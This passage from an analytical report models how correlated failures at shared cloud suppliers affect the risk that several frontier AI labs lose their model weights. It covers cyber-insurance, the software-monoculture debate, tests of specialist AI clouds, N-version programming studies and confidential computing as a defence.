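| Only the loss of all four does harm | 0.000006 | 0.025 | 0.050 |

In the first four rows, one unit is the harm done by a single theft. In the last row, it is the harm done by losing all four, so the figures can be compared along each row but not always down a column.

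When failures are independent and rare, most years with a failure involve only one lab (about 92% of them in this example). Complete sharing is therefore worse than complete independence if losing all four labs' weights at once would do more than roughly four times the harm of losing one lab's.

### Shared events that reach only some labs

An intruder inside a shared supplier may get only some of the labs' weights, so a model in which a common event always hits every lab is too crude for weight theft. Suppose instead that someone breaks into the supplier in 10% of years and then has a separate 50% chance of getting each lab's weights. Each lab's risk is again 5%. At least one lab loses its weights in 9.4% of years, and all four lose theirs in 0.6%.

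If harm is the square of the number of labs hit, the expected loss is 0.50, almost the same as in the half-shared case, even though all four labs are hit together only a quarter as often. The losses are close because squared harm depends only on how often each pair of labs is hit together, which is about 2.5% of years in both cases. If harm occurs only when every lab is hit, the rate for pairs isn't enough to calculate the expected loss.

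Labs can also fall together without any shared event, simply because they are weak against the same attacks. Littlewood and Strigini (2004), in *Redundancy and Diversity in Security*, worked out the probabilities for two intrusion detectors, A and B, facing the same unknown attack:

P(both fail) = P(A fails) × P(B fails) + covariance

The covariance measures how much A and B tend to fail against the same attacks. It is zero if their weaknesses are unrelated and negative if each is strong where the other is weak.

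The same formula applies to labs. Suppose each year brings one of two equally likely kinds of attack, and each of two labs has a 9% chance of being breached by one kind and a 1% chance of being breached by the other. Each lab's average risk is 5%, so if their breaches were independent, both would be breached in 0.25% of years. That figure rises to 0.41% if both labs are weak against the same kind of attack, and falls to 0.09% if they have opposite weaknesses.

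Littlewood and Strigini warn that claims of independent failure are hard to justify and rarely, if ever, correct. In some experiments with separately written versions of the same software, the covariance between failures was far larger than the product of the individual failure probabilities. The independent column in the tables is therefore better read as a benchmark than as a description of labs that use different suppliers.

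They also explain that probability in this kind of calculation describes the defender's uncertainty, which answers the common objection that deliberate attacks are not random. An attacker may know exactly what they intend to do, but the defender does not know when or how the next successful attack will come.

They concede that past data are almost no help in predicting a one-off attack by a hostile government. They think the method is strongest at making comparisons that hold over a wide range of numbers. Whether correlation raises or lowers the expected loss is one such comparison, because the answer depends on the pattern of harm and would be the same if each lab's risk were 1%.

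### Misuse, lost leads, sabotage and outages

Nobody appears to have measured how harm grows with the number of AI labs hit, so matching real harms to these patterns takes judgement.

Misuse is the clearest case of harm that levels off as more models are stolen. Someone who wants a stolen model for cyberattacks, or for help making a weapon, gets most of what they need from the first one, so a second model of similar ability adds little. In this case, correlation should lower the expected loss.

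A single break-in at a supplier is likely to leave all the stolen models with one group, while separate thefts may arm several groups with different aims. This is another reason to expect less misuse when models are stolen together than when the same number are stolen separately. The argument is weaker if the models have different strengths. If one lab's model is better at hacking and another's at biology, the theft of the second model could do as much harm as the theft of the first.

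The loss of a lead over a rival country is harder to classify. If four labs have models of about equal ability, a rival that steals one model catches up with all four, so the first theft does most of the harm. If the labs lead in different areas, the rival has to steal from each lab to remove every advantage. A government that mainly wants at least one of its labs to stay ahead would then be hurt most by an event that hits every lab. The financial damage to the labs is probably closer to additive, since each loses the advantage it paid for.

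The loss from sabotage probably does accelerate as more labs are affected. Customers can switch from a sabotaged model to a sound one, and researchers can compare two labs' models to see whether one is behaving strangely, but neither helps if the same altered software package has damaged every lab's model. On the other hand, tampering at four labs gives four security teams a chance to notice it, and one team can warn the rest, as happened after Anthropic found Irregular's error.

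Substitution also matters for outages. When one lab's service goes down, its customers can send their requests to another lab if they have arranged this and the other lab has enough spare capacity. One outage may therefore do fairly little harm, but customers have no alternative if every lab is down at once. For customers who depend on a single lab and have no fallback, the total loss is the sum of the losses from each outage, whether or not the outages coincide.

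A shared supplier may reduce one expected loss while increasing another. A government worried mainly about terrorists getting hold of a model could therefore tolerate correlation that would be dangerous if it worried mainly about sabotage or outages.

### Several copies of one lab's weights

A single lab faces a related problem when it stores its weights with more than one cloud company. Suppose each copy has a 5% chance each year of being stolen and, separately, a 5% chance of becoming unavailable. If the clouds fail independently, keeping two copies raises the lab's risk of theft to 9.75%, because a thief needs only one of them. But the risk that both copies are unavailable falls to 0.25%. A third copy would raise the theft risk to 14.3% and reduce the risk that all the copies are unavailable to about 0.01%.

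For a lab with two complete copies, correlation between the clouds lowers the risk of theft and raises the risk of an outage. If half of each cloud's risk comes from events that hit both, the theft risk falls to 7.4% and the outage risk rises to 2.6%. If all of it does, both risks are 5%.

*Beyond Just Data Privacy* (Mungamuru and Garcia-Molina, 2007) studies the same trade-off for stored data. It describes a system that deletes everything it receives, so no one can steal its data, but the system is useless. A system that copies its data to many sites keeps the data available, but a thief can steal it from any of them. Between these extremes, an owner can split the data so that a thief needs more than one piece.

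In one example, two sites hold encrypted copies of a database and a third site holds the key to both. Each site has a one-in-four chance of a break-in and, separately, a one-in-four chance of losing what it stores. The probability that an attacker can read the database is 7/64, or about 11%, and the probability that the owner loses it is 19/64, or about 30%. With two unencrypted copies and no key, these probabilities would be about 44% and 6%. Encryption makes theft much less likely, but the owner loses the database if the key is lost.

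Another method, secret sharing, avoids relying on a single key. The owner splits the data into several shares, and any large enough group of them can restore the original. If three clouds each hold one share and any two shares are enough, a thief has to break into two clouds, and the owner can still recover the data after losing one share.

The table applies these arrangements to a lab's weights, at 5% for each risk at each independent site.

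| Arrangement | Theft | Total loss of access |
|---|---|---|
| One full copy | 5% | 5% |
| Two full copies | 9.75% | 0.25% |
| Two encrypted copies, key at a third site | 0.49% | 5.2% |
| Three shares, any two sufficient | 0.73% | 0.73% |

Secret sharing reduces both risks compared with a single copy, but by less if the clouds tend to fail together. If half of each cloud's risk came from events that hit all three, both risks would be about 2.7%. If all of it did, they would be back at 5%. Correlation makes theft more likely when data is split between clouds, but not when each cloud holds a full copy.

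Splitting is also more practical for backups than for models in use, because a lab that serves its model from three clouds normally has to keep a usable copy on each.

Labs that spread copies of their model weights across the same clouds are more likely to have them stolen together. Suppose clouds A and B each have a 5% yearly chance of a break-in, independent of each other, and a break-in exposes every copy stored there. If two labs each keep full copies at both clouds, each has a 9.75% yearly risk of theft, and any break-in exposes both labs' weights. If one lab used only A and the other only B, each would have a 5% risk, and both would suffer thefts in only 0.25% of years. However, if outages were as likely as break-ins, using separate clouds would raise the chance that at least one lab loses access to its weights in a given year from 0.25% to 9.75%. OpenAI and Anthropic both rent from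 Amazon, Microsoft and Google, although neither has published a list of where it keeps its weights.

### Longer repairs after simultaneous failures

For outages, simultaneous failures can be worse simply because they take longer to repair. Chen, Kataria and Krishnan (2011), in *Correlated Failures, Diversification, and Information Security Risk Management*, modelled a company whose computers run two kinds of software. An attack can exploit a flaw in the first kind, in the second, or in both. If an attack threatens *N* computers and each has a chance π of failing, the average number of failures is *N*π, however correlated they are. The variance, a measure of how widely the number swings around that average, does depend on correlation:

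variance = *N*π(1 − π) × [1 + (*N* − 1)ρ]

Here ρ is the correlation between failures of any two computers, from 0 if they fail independently to 1 if they always fail together. If we replace the computers with the four labs, the variance is 0.19 with independent failures and 0.76 with complete sharing.

A wide swing in the number of failures matters because a company has a limited number of people to make repairs. Chen and colleagues used a queueing model, in which failed computers wait their turn for repair, to calculate the cost of the downtime. Suppose one crew can repair one lab's systems per day. If the four labs fail at different times, they lose one day each, or four days in all. If they fail together, they lose one, two, three and four days, or ten in all. If each lab has a 5% chance of failing in a year, failing together rather than separately raises the expected downtime from about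 0.20 days a year to 0.50, although the average number of failures is the same.

Running more than one kind of software breaks up large failures. Suppose a company runs each of two kinds on half of its computers, and the two kinds attract equal numbers of attacks, a fifth of which exploit a flaw common to both. According to Chen and colleagues' formulas, the company would suffer 1.8 times as many attacks as if it ran only one kind, but each would disable only 56% as many computers on average. The total number of computer failures is unchanged, but they arrive in smaller groups, so the repair crew can keep up.

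Diversification usually lowers risk without lowering the average loss, as when an investor spreads money over many shares. *On Software Diversification, Correlated Failures and Risk Management*, a working paper by Chen and colleagues, concludes that using the same software everywhere raises the expected loss itself, so even a company that is indifferent to risk would gain from diversity. The company would still have to weigh that gain against the cost of running less compatible systems, and the paper also allows for spending more on preventing attacks or on repair staff instead.

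How well the model fits AI labs depends on who does the repairs. After CrowdStrike's faulty update, staff had to fix many machines by hand, so customers whose machines failed together probably waited longer. But Microsoft repaired the flaw in Entra ID for every customer at once. When one central repair is enough, four simultaneous failures may take less work to fix than four separate ones. The model also covers only downtime, so it does not apply to stolen weights.

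### Correlation within and between firms

*Models and Measures for Correlation in Cyber-Insurance* (Böhme and Kataria, 2006) distinguishes internal correlation, where one event hits many systems within a firm, from global correlation, where it hits many firms. An insider attack may damage much of one firm's network but rarely affects other firms, so it has high internal and low global correlation. Computer worms, which spread by themselves, can have high global correlation. Some that exploited flaws in Windows infected millions of computers around the world.

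Internal correlation matters to a lab that keeps several copies of its weights, while global correlation matters to anyone concerned about the labs as a group. A corrupt engineer at one lab might have access to every copy of that lab's weights but none of its competitors'. A signing key stolen from one cloud company might expose several labs, but not the copies they keep elsewhere. Keeping copies on several clouds would help keep the model available after an attack using the stolen key, but might do nothing to stop the engineer.

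Böhme and Kataria, in *On the Limits of Cyber-Insurance* (2006), argue that internal correlation influences whether a firm seeks insurance, while global correlation influences the premium an insurer sets. Suppose an insurer promises $1 billion to any of the four labs that loses its weights. The average payout is $200 million a year, whatever the correlation. But to pay every claim in 99% of years, the insurer needs $2 billion if the labs fail independently and $4 billion if half or all of their risk is shared. Setting aside the extra money is expensive, so the premium rises even though the average loss does not.

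Estimating the correlation is harder than showing why it matters. Earlier evidence was anecdotal, so Böhme and Kataria used records from honeynets, networks of decoy computers that attract and log attacks. They obtained only rough ranges for the correlation. Attacks on decoys are also a poor guide to a state's attempt to steal model weights from particular labs.

Risk analysts often define risk as the probability of a loss multiplied by its size. Böhme, Laube and Riek (2019), in *A Fundamental Approach to Cyber Risk Analysis*, point out that this formula does not distinguish individual losses from the combined losses of a single event. They write that the early cyber-insurance market developed more slowly than predicted, partly because there were few claims in the 1990s. Some took this as a sign that risk was building up. Fear of a "cyber hurricane" then led reinsurers, which insure other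 insurers, to stop covering cyber risk in the early 2000s.

Years without a theft are weaker evidence of safety when failures are correlated. If four labs each have a 5% risk every year and fail independently, the chance of ten years without a theft is only 13%. If half of their risk is shared, the chance is 27%, and if all of it is shared, the chance is 60%. The lack of any confirmed theft from a frontier lab is therefore less reassuring if the labs' main danger is a rare failure at a supplier they all use.

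## Whether one shared supplier is safer than several

The calculations so far held each lab's yearly risk of losing its weights at 5%, but a lab's choice of supplier changes that risk. A large cloud company may protect the weights better than a small one. It may also attract attackers who would ignore a company that served only one lab.

### What a large supplier can do better

Much of the cost of good security is fixed. A company needs roughly the same team to investigate foreign spies whether it has ten customers or ten thousand, so a large supplier can hire specialists whom most of its customers could not afford. The security writer Bruce Schneier similarly argued in *The Dangers of a Software Monoculture* (2010), an essay on his site, that one operating system locked down by experts is far more secure than two set up by less expert administrators.

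Using several suppliers also gives a lab's own staff more to watch. A company that runs two operating systems must track the security flaws in both, as RedMonk's *monoculture or mass hysteria* (2003) points out. A lab that rents from three cloud providers has three sets of access rules to maintain and three kinds of logs to read.

A supplier with many customers can use what it learns from an attack on one of them to find and protect other victims, as Microsoft did after the State Department noticed the stolen-key attack. A single repair may also protect every customer, as with the Entra ID flaw. But a supplier's mistakes can spread just as widely, as CrowdStrike's faulty update did.

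Most of these advantages come from the supplier's size, not from several labs sharing it. Amazon, Google and Microsoft already have so many customers that a second or third frontier lab probably adds little to their general expertise. Economies of scale are therefore a good reason to choose a large cloud company over a small one, but a much weaker reason for several labs to choose the same large one. Protecting model weights is unusual work, though, and a supplier might get better at it by doing it for several labs.

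### How sharing can make an attack worthwhile

The technology policy blog Freedom to Tinker (2004) used the term "monoculture penalty" for the extra risk of using a popular product. According to the blog, attackers prefer common products because they offer more victims, and malware spreads faster when most of the machines it tries run the product it can infect. Faster spread matters mainly for worms, but the preference for common products also matters for the theft of model weights, because an attacker can use the work of one break-in against every lab that shares the supplier.

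Suppose a criminal group could prepare an attack on a cloud company for $30 million, with a 50% chance of getting in. Each lab's weights would be worth $20 million to the group, but finding and copying them would cost another $2 million per lab. If *n* labs use the supplier, then:

expected profit = 50% × *n* × ($20 million − $2 million) − $30 million

| Labs using the supplier | Expected gain from the break-in | Expected profit after preparation |
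|---|---|---|
| One | $9 million | −$21 million |
| Two | $18 million | −$12 million |
| Three | $27 million | −$3 million |
| Four | $36 million | $6 million |

A group that cared only about money would attack the supplier only after the fourth lab became a customer. All four labs would then face a 50% chance of a break-in, up from zero for the first three. The fourth lab has little reason to consider this when it signs its contract, because most of the added risk falls on its competitors.

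The supplier can prevent this without becoming impregnable. With four labs as customers, the attack becomes unprofitable if it costs more than $36 million to prepare or has less than about a 42% chance of success. The labs can also help by protecting their weights better. If this raised the cost of copying each set from $2 million to $6 million, the attacker's expected gain would fall to $28 million, less than the cost of preparation.

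These figures are invented, and real attackers value the weights differently. A group that wants only one powerful model to misuse would gain little more from attacking a supplier with four labs than a supplier with one. A spy agency does not need to make a profit, but it has to decide where to use a limited number of skilled people. If it wants to know what every lab is doing, it would get more from attacking a supplier they all use.

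Sharing a supplier can also weaken the pressure on it to improve. *CyberInsecurity* (Geer, Pfleeger and colleagues, 2003) argued that Microsoft's customers could not easily punish it for poor security because their files and programs tied them to Windows. The Review Board's criticism of Microsoft two decades later fits this argument. But the Board also found better controls at other very large cloud companies, so market power cannot be the whole explanation.

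Frontier labs have more bargaining power than an ordinary Windows customer, because they spend billions of dollars and several already use more than one cloud provider. But a long contract, such as Anthropic's with Amazon, makes it harder for a lab to threaten to leave.

### How safe a shared supplier has to be

Suppose four labs can either use four separate suppliers, each with an independent 5% yearly risk of a break-in, or all use one supplier. If a break-in at the shared supplier exposes every lab's weights, the two choices are equally bad when:

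shared supplier's yearly risk = expected loss with four separate suppliers ÷ harm from losing all four labs' weights

If harm is the square of the number of labs hit, for example, the expected loss with separate suppliers is 0.23 units and the harm from losing all four labs' weights is 16 units. A shared supplier is then safer only if its risk is below 0.23 ÷ 16, or about 1.4%. The table gives the break-even risk for each of the earlier patterns of harm.

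| How the harm grows | Expected loss, separate suppliers | Harm if all four are hit | Break-even risk for the shared supplier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The first theft does all the harm | 0.185 | 1 | 18.5% |
| Each later theft does half as much as the first | 0.193 | 2.5 | 7.7% |
| Every theft does equal harm | 0.20 | 4 | 5% |
| Harm is the square of the number of labs | 0.23 | 16 | 1.4% |
| Only the loss of all four does harm | 0.000006 | 1 | 0.0006% |

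If the main fear is that terrorists will get hold of one capable model, the shared supplier can be more than three times as likely to fail as each separate one and still be the better choice. If harm grows with the square of the number of labs breached, the shared supplier has to be about three and a half times as safe as each separate one. Anyone who mainly fears losing every lab at once should want the labs to use different suppliers, because no shared supplier could plausibly be as safe as the last row requires.

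The standard is less strict if the supplier can contain a break-in. Suppose an intruder who gets into the shared supplier has a separate 50% chance of reaching each lab's weights. With squared harm, the average harm from a break-in falls from 16 units to 5, and the break-even risk rises from 1.4% to 4.6%. Containing break-ins this well could therefore reduce expected harm about as much as making them two-thirds less likely.

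A lab cannot tell from a supplier's record whether the supplier meets the standard. A supplier with a 1.4% annual risk of a break-in, or about one every 70 years, would get through a decade without one about 87% of the time, but a supplier with a 5% risk would still do so about 60% of the time. A lab therefore has to judge a supplier mostly by its security practices.

### The argument over software monoculture

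Computer security experts argued about a similar choice two decades ago. In 2003, when the great majority of personal computers ran Microsoft software, Geer, Schneier and five other specialists warned in *CyberInsecurity* that this "monoculture" left most of the world's computers open to the same attacks at the same time. Two worms, Nimda and Slammer, had recently spread rapidly because so many machines had the same flaws.

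Geer and colleagues based their argument on the difference between duplication and diversity. A spare computer protects against a random breakdown, but if it runs the same software as the original, one attack can disable both. They compared diversity to a farmer's decision to grow more than one crop, and proposed that no operating system should run on more than half the computers in a government or a critical industry.

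Some of the evidence in "CyberInsecurity: The Cost of Monopoly" was weaker than its argument. The paper suggested, without counting flaws, that Microsoft's operating systems should have 15 to 35 times as many as competing ones. The figure came from estimates that Microsoft's code was four to six times as long and a rule of thumb that complexity grows with the square of length.

The report's publisher, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, had warned about Microsoft during the US antitrust case and had pressed the European Union to act. Computerworld's *Anti-Microsoft security report mired in politics* suggested that the experts may have undermined their independence by working with the association. It also reported that Geer's employer, the security consultancy @stake, had fired him over the report. The association's interest is a reason to be careful with the figures, but it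 doesn't affect whether identical machines share flaws.

By 2010 Schneier had come to criticize the argument he had helped to make. Besides citing economies of scale, he objected that companies can buy only a little diversity. A potato crop may include hundreds of varieties, but a company might manage two operating systems, which he considered little better than one.

If four AI labs share one supplier, adding a second can achieve most of the reduction in expected loss that four separate suppliers would, provided the two fail independently. Suppose each supplier serves two labs and has a 5% risk of a break-in that exposes both. The chance that all four labs lose their weights is then 0.25%, compared with 5% if they all share one supplier. If harm grows with the square of the number of labs exposed, the expected loss falls from 0.80 with one supplier to 0.42 with two, compared with 0.23 with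 four.

Schneier on Security also argues that a network's security depends mainly on its weakest part, so a mixture of systems gives an attacker more ways in. If one lab keeps full copies of its weights with several suppliers, an attacker may only need to breach the weakest supplier to steal them. But if each lab uses a single supplier and the labs' systems are not connected, one lab's weak supplier does not endanger the other labs.

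### Birman and Schneider's case for uniform systems

The most careful criticism came from Ken Birman and Fred Schneider of Cornell University. In October 2007, they held a workshop with 18 speakers to consider the risk of a US Air Force plan to put nearly identical software on all its new desktop computers. The workshop's report, *Homogeneous Enclave Software Vs Controlled Heterogeneous Enclave Software* (Schneider 2008), divides attacks into three types because uniform software affects each type differently.

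A configuration attack exploits a mistake in how someone set up a machine, such as a service left exposed to the internet. Uniformity helps prevent these attacks because experts can design one setup carefully and use it everywhere. If every machine is set up differently, somebody will probably get at least one of them wrong.

A technology attack exploits an error in the software itself, such as the Nvidia container flaw. Uniformity makes these attacks worse because the same one works on every machine.

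In a trust attack, the intruder takes over one machine and uses it to reach others that trust it. Diversity can help the attacker, who needs only one way in and has more kinds of flaw to choose from when the machines differ. The thefts that began with Cursor's key at Fireworks were close to this type, since the attacker used access that one company had granted to another.

The workshop recommended that the Air Force go ahead with uniform desktops but add automated diversity, which randomly rearranges a program's internals, for example where it keeps data in memory, so that each computer runs a slightly different version. An attack written for one version will usually crash the others instead of taking them over. Birman and Schneider (2009), in *The Monoculture Risk Put into Context*, called this combination "a very sensible defense".

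Automated diversity turns some thefts into outages. The Air Force had to worry about outages because it needs its computers to work in combat. A lab that fears the theft of its weights more than a few hours of downtime should welcome that trade. But the technique would not have stopped the forged tokens at Microsoft, since a stolen signing key works regardless of how a program arranges its memory.

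The recommendation also depended on a belief that most attacks at the time exploited configuration mistakes. The workshop participants had no data on this and thought the US National Security Agency probably did. Schneider also warned that attackers would change their methods once the easy mistakes were gone, and that breaking into the software that runs many virtual machines on one server would be a "high-payoff compromise". Cloud companies now rely heavily on such software.

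Neither side won the argument outright. Geer later wrote in ACM Queue that whether identical computers help or harm security was the most head-scratching question in the debate. There is also still no agreed way to measure a monoculture. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law simulated a Chinese attack on two US agencies with different degrees of uniformity, and found no specific threshold for when a monoculture exists. A rule like the proposed 50% limit would first have to define whether it applies to contracts, machines, copies of the weights or something else.

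### Specialist AI clouds in 2026

*Most Neoclouds Suck At Security* (2026), by the research firm SemiAnalysis, provides the best recent evidence on how suppliers compare. From April to July 2026, SemiAnalysis rented or borrowed machines from specialist AI clouds and examined them as a customer would. It tested 32 clusters (groups of linked machines) from 25 providers in depth. It compared the installed software with public lists of known flaws, checked how well each provider separated its customers, and tried some known attacks. It did not look for new flaws.

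The testers found basic mistakes. One provider gave its customers a dashboard showing how their own machines were performing, but the access key behind it could read the records of every other customer, including banks, telephone companies and a national intelligence agency. At another provider, a wrong network setting let the testers see the names of 532 machines and connections, some of which belonged to other customers.

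In the worst case, several customers of one provider shared the software that managed their machines, and some of that software was more than two years out of date. The testers took an afternoon to build an attack that let one customer run programs on another's machines. They tried it only between two accounts of their own. The provider fixed the problem after several reminders over a few months.

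The Nvidia container flaw was still exploitable at several providers at least nine months after Nvidia published a fix. The testers escaped from a container and took control of the virtual machine it ran in. They did not try to break out of the virtual machine, which was a second barrier between them and other customers.

The larger clouds generally had better systems for finding and fixing flaws. Microsoft and Google pay outside researchers six-figure sums for reporting the most serious ones, whereas SemiAnalysis knew of only one specialist cloud, Together, that paid anything. Only a handful of the specialist clouds automatically tracked new security notices, and most of the others updated their software once a month or less often. But Microsoft's Azure, which passed every version check in one comparison, was running an outdated Nvidia driver elsewhere.

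SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in these results. It sells research on the industry, publishes ratings of AI clouds, and used the article to promote its own security checker. When a provider was slow to respond, SemiAnalysis sometimes told that provider's customers and investors what it had found. But every provider either confirmed a repair in writing or let the testers verify one, which suggests that the faults were real.

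The findings are better evidence of what can go wrong than of how often it does. The article concentrates on the most alarming examples, and one provider blamed a wrong setting on the rush to get machines ready for the test. Both could make security look worse than it usually is. But the providers also knew who was testing them, so they could have taken more care than usual, which would make security look better. Outsiders cannot tell which effect is larger.

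Frontier labs also buy a different service from the one in the worst examples. According to SemiAnalysis, they rent whole machines, do not trust the provider's network, and generally give the provider's staff read-only access to their systems at most. This should protect them from most of the mistakes that exposed one customer to another.

A lab that takes over a rented machine from another customer might inherit a compromised network card. Many AI clouds use Nvidia's BlueField card, which contains its own small computer and helps keep customers' traffic separate. By default, whoever controls the main machine can also alter the card, and on a rented machine that may be the customer. The alterations can survive when the provider wipes the machine for its next customer. SemiAnalysis had checked only a few providers for this access and found it open on at least one machine.

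Adding a weaker supplier can do a lab more harm than good. Suppose a lab stores its model weights with a cloud provider that has a 5% yearly risk of theft, then puts a second full copy with a specialist provider that has a 15% risk. If the risks are independent, the yearly chance of theft rises from 5% to about 19%. A lab with a good main supplier should therefore be reluctant to put full copies anywhere less secure, even if it wants a second source of computing power. It could still send the second supplier work that does not require its best model.

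### Whether separate suppliers fail independently

The case for several suppliers depends on their not all making the same mistake. Software engineers made a similar assumption in N-version programming, in which separate teams write their own versions of a program and a computer takes a majority vote on each answer. If the versions fail independently, the vote hides most of their errors.

*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) directly tested whether separately written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities, mostly undergraduates and master's students, wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch a missile interceptor. They were not allowed to discuss the work with one another. Each version had to pass 200 trial cases before the researchers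 ran all 27 on the same million cases and compared their answers with those of a thoroughly tested reference program.

The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 of the 27 succeeded more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together in 1,255 cases, including two cases in which eight failed at once. The researchers' test statistic implies that independent failures would have produced only about 126 such cases.

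The students had often misunderstood the same difficult parts of the problem. For example, a program can decide whether three points lie on a straight line by checking whether the angle between them is 0 or 180 degrees, but more than one student forgot about 180. In their early analysis, Knight and Leveson found that about half of all the faults affected at least two programs. All of these shared faults involved programs from both universities, so having different teachers and workplaces had not been enough to keep students from making the same mistakes.

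Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI systems in place of the students. They used five coding tools, 23 models and three programming languages to produce 69 programs, of which 48 passed the 200 trial cases. In the million-case test, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 times expected if their failures had been independent.

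The failures again clustered around a few difficult parts of the task. One part is to check whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the circle that passes through all three points, but a smaller circle can sometimes contain them. Programs written in different languages by models from different companies made this mistake.

Voting still reduced failures on average. Ron and colleagues tried every possible group of three programs and found an average of 131 failures for a group, compared with 387 for a single program. They consider this the strongest evidence so far that the method is useful with coding agents. Much of the improvement came from one very bad program, which accounted for more than half of all the failures but which the other two programs in a group could usually outvote. Voting could not correct a mistake that two of the three programs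 shared, and some groups still failed 419 times.

Neither experiment applies directly to cloud companies. A missile program is tiny compared with a cloud, and both studies used random test cases, whereas an attacker would look for the cases in which many systems fail. More importantly, the benefit that Ron and colleagues found from voting does not extend to theft. Voting protects a program because the majority can overrule one bad answer, but if a thief takes a complete copy of a lab's weights from one supplier, the others cannot undo the theft. The experiments are still strong evidence that work done separately can contain the same mistakes.

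Studies of real products are more encouraging. *Analysis of operating system diversity for intrusion tolerance* (Garcia, Bessani and colleagues, 2013) examined 18 years of reported flaws in 11 operating systems and found that several combinations had few in common, though it cautioned that the public flaw database it used has limitations. The result suggests that diversity can work if someone chooses the products for their differences. *Software Diversity for Improved Network Security* similarly assumes deliberate choice, using a model of spreading viruses to find the best arrangement of products when different products may share flaws.

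Suppliers may become more alike if they all use AI to write and check their software. Ghanem (2026), in *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, argues that two organisations with separate staff, management and finances can still have the same blind spots because they use the same model. Using different models may not help much, since developers often train them on the same public code. Ghanem cites an analysis of about 331,000 programs from nine leading models, in which at least 62% had security flaws and the models made broadly the same errors. Ghanem acknowledges that nobody has yet measured whether AI systems that build, defend and attack software all fail together, and treats this as a hypothesis.

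In *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, Butler and Finelli of NASA argued that experiments cannot justify assuming that failures are independent when a system must be extremely reliable. The same problem affects the claim that four separate suppliers have only a 0.0006% chance of all being breached in the same year, since no lab could observe suppliers for long enough to check it.

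How safe a single shared supplier must be to break even depends on whether separate suppliers share some weaknesses. The next table repeats the calculation for four separate suppliers, each with a 5% risk, half of which comes from events that hit all four.

| How the harm grows | Break-even risk if the separate suppliers are independent | Break-even risk if half their risk is shared |
|---|---|---|
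| The first theft does all the harm | 18.5% | 12.1% |
| Each later theft does half as much as the first | 7.7% | 6.4% |
| Every theft does equal harm | 5% | 5% |
| Harm is the square of the number of labs | 1.4% | 3.2% |
| Only the loss of all four does harm | 0.0006% | 2.5% |

Shared weaknesses bring every figure closer to 5%, so the choice between one supplier and several matters less and the quality of each supplier matters more. With squared harm, a single supplier would now need a risk below 3.2% instead of 1.4%. A very good cloud company could plausibly be that much safer than four ordinary ones, but a large cloud company would find it harder to be that much safer than its main rivals, which have similar resources.

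## Technical limits on what a supplier's failure can reach

A lab has little control over how well Amazon or Nvidia defends itself, but it can limit what an intruder there could take. Some measures lower the risk to every lab by making a break-in at the supplier less likely. Others make it harder for an intruder who has taken one lab's weights to take another's.

Suppose, as before, that someone breaks into a shared supplier in 10% of years and then has a separate 50% chance of reaching each lab's weights. The table shows what three improvements would do for two labs.

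| Improvement | Each lab's yearly risk | Both labs fall | Chance that the second falls if the first does |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 2.5% | 50% |
| The supplier halves the number of break-ins | 2.5% | 1.25% | 50% |
| Each lab adds its own defence, which stops half of intruders | 2.5% | 0.6% | 25% |
| Both labs add the same defence, which stops half of intruders from reaching either | 2.5% | 1.25% | 50% |

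All three improvements halve each lab's own risk, but only the separate defences lower the last figure, because an intruder has to get past each of them. A defence that both labs share, like a safer supplier, helps them both, but once an intruder gets past it, the second lab is as exposed as it was before.

### Encryption keys held by the lab

When a lab stores its weights with a cloud company, either the company or the lab can control the encryption key. If the company keeps every tenant's key in one system, an intruder there may be able to read the stored files of several labs. If each lab holds its own key, the intruder has to steal each key separately. The European standards body ETSI includes separate keys for each tenant in a specification for AI computing platforms, according to Help Net Security's *ETSI sets security requirements for AI data centers and cloud platforms*. The specification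 also bans remote access to root accounts, which have unlimited rights over a machine.

How much a separate key helps depends on where the lab keeps it. The cloud company's key service is convenient, but it relies on the company's identity system to control who may use the key. An intruder who can pose as the lab's administrator, as the Entra ID flaw allowed, may be able to use the service to decrypt the weights. A lab can avoid this by keeping the key on its own hardware outside the cloud. The lab then has to keep that hardware running, because the model cannot start without the key.

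Even a key held outside the cloud does not protect a model while it is running. To answer a request, a chip multiplies numbers derived from the user's text by the model's weights. This requires the weights in readable form, so the lab has to let the rented machine decrypt them. Anyone who controls the machine may then be able to copy the weights from its memory without the key. This exposure is continuous if the lab serves customers around the clock.

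1Password could prevent its own servers from opening customers' vaults because customers' devices open them instead. A company that hosts a model cannot do this, because its machines need access to the model to run it. Customer-held keys therefore protect backups and stored copies well, but protect a model in use poorly. Gekker and colleagues say this is why OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind have each identified confidential computing as important for protecting their most capable models.

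### Confidential computing with attestation

Confidential computing tries to close this gap by making the weights readable only inside protected hardware. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes how it works on a machine with an Intel processor and Nvidia's AI chips. A lab could use such a machine as follows:

1. The processor starts the lab's virtual machine in encrypted memory. The cloud company's software never has the keys to that memory.
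2. The AI chips start in a confidential mode, in which they encrypt their links to the processor and to each other.
3. The processor and the AI chips each produce an attestation, a signed report of what they are running. Anyone can trace the signatures back to the manufacturer's root of trust, the secret on which all its other signatures depend.
4. The lab's key server checks the signatures and compares the reports with a list of approved software.
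5. If everything matches, the key server releases the key, and the virtual machine decrypts the weights.

A cloud administrator who looked at the machine's memory would then see only encrypted data, as would a neighbouring tenant who had broken out of a container. If each lab runs its own key server with its own list, an intruder who tricks one server still has to trick the next, although both servers rely on the same manufacturer's signatures.

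Attestation shows which software is running but does not show that it is safe. If a lab had approved a build containing the malicious version of LiteLLM, the attestation report would have matched the list of approved builds and the server would have released the key.

The protection is also weaker for AI chips than for ordinary processors. A paper by Anthropic and Pattern Labs (now Irregular) considers two designs, one in which the AI chip protects its own memory and one in which a protected area on the processor extends its protection to the chip. Nvidia's approach still relies heavily on the processor. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (2025), a security study of that approach, finds that the virtual machine on the processor has full rights to configure the AI chip. A flaw in the processor's protection can therefore expose the AI chip too, and researchers have found several such flaws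 in both Intel's and AMD's designs.

The most detailed statement of what AI chips should do instead comes from Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues (2026), in *SL5 Standard for AI Security*. It is a first draft of the requirements for withstanding the most capable states, written with security staff from frontier labs. It requires each AI chip to:

- prove its identity and firmware with a key built into its hardware
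- block the host machine from its memory, even if the host's administrator tries to override this
- encrypt everything it sends to other chips
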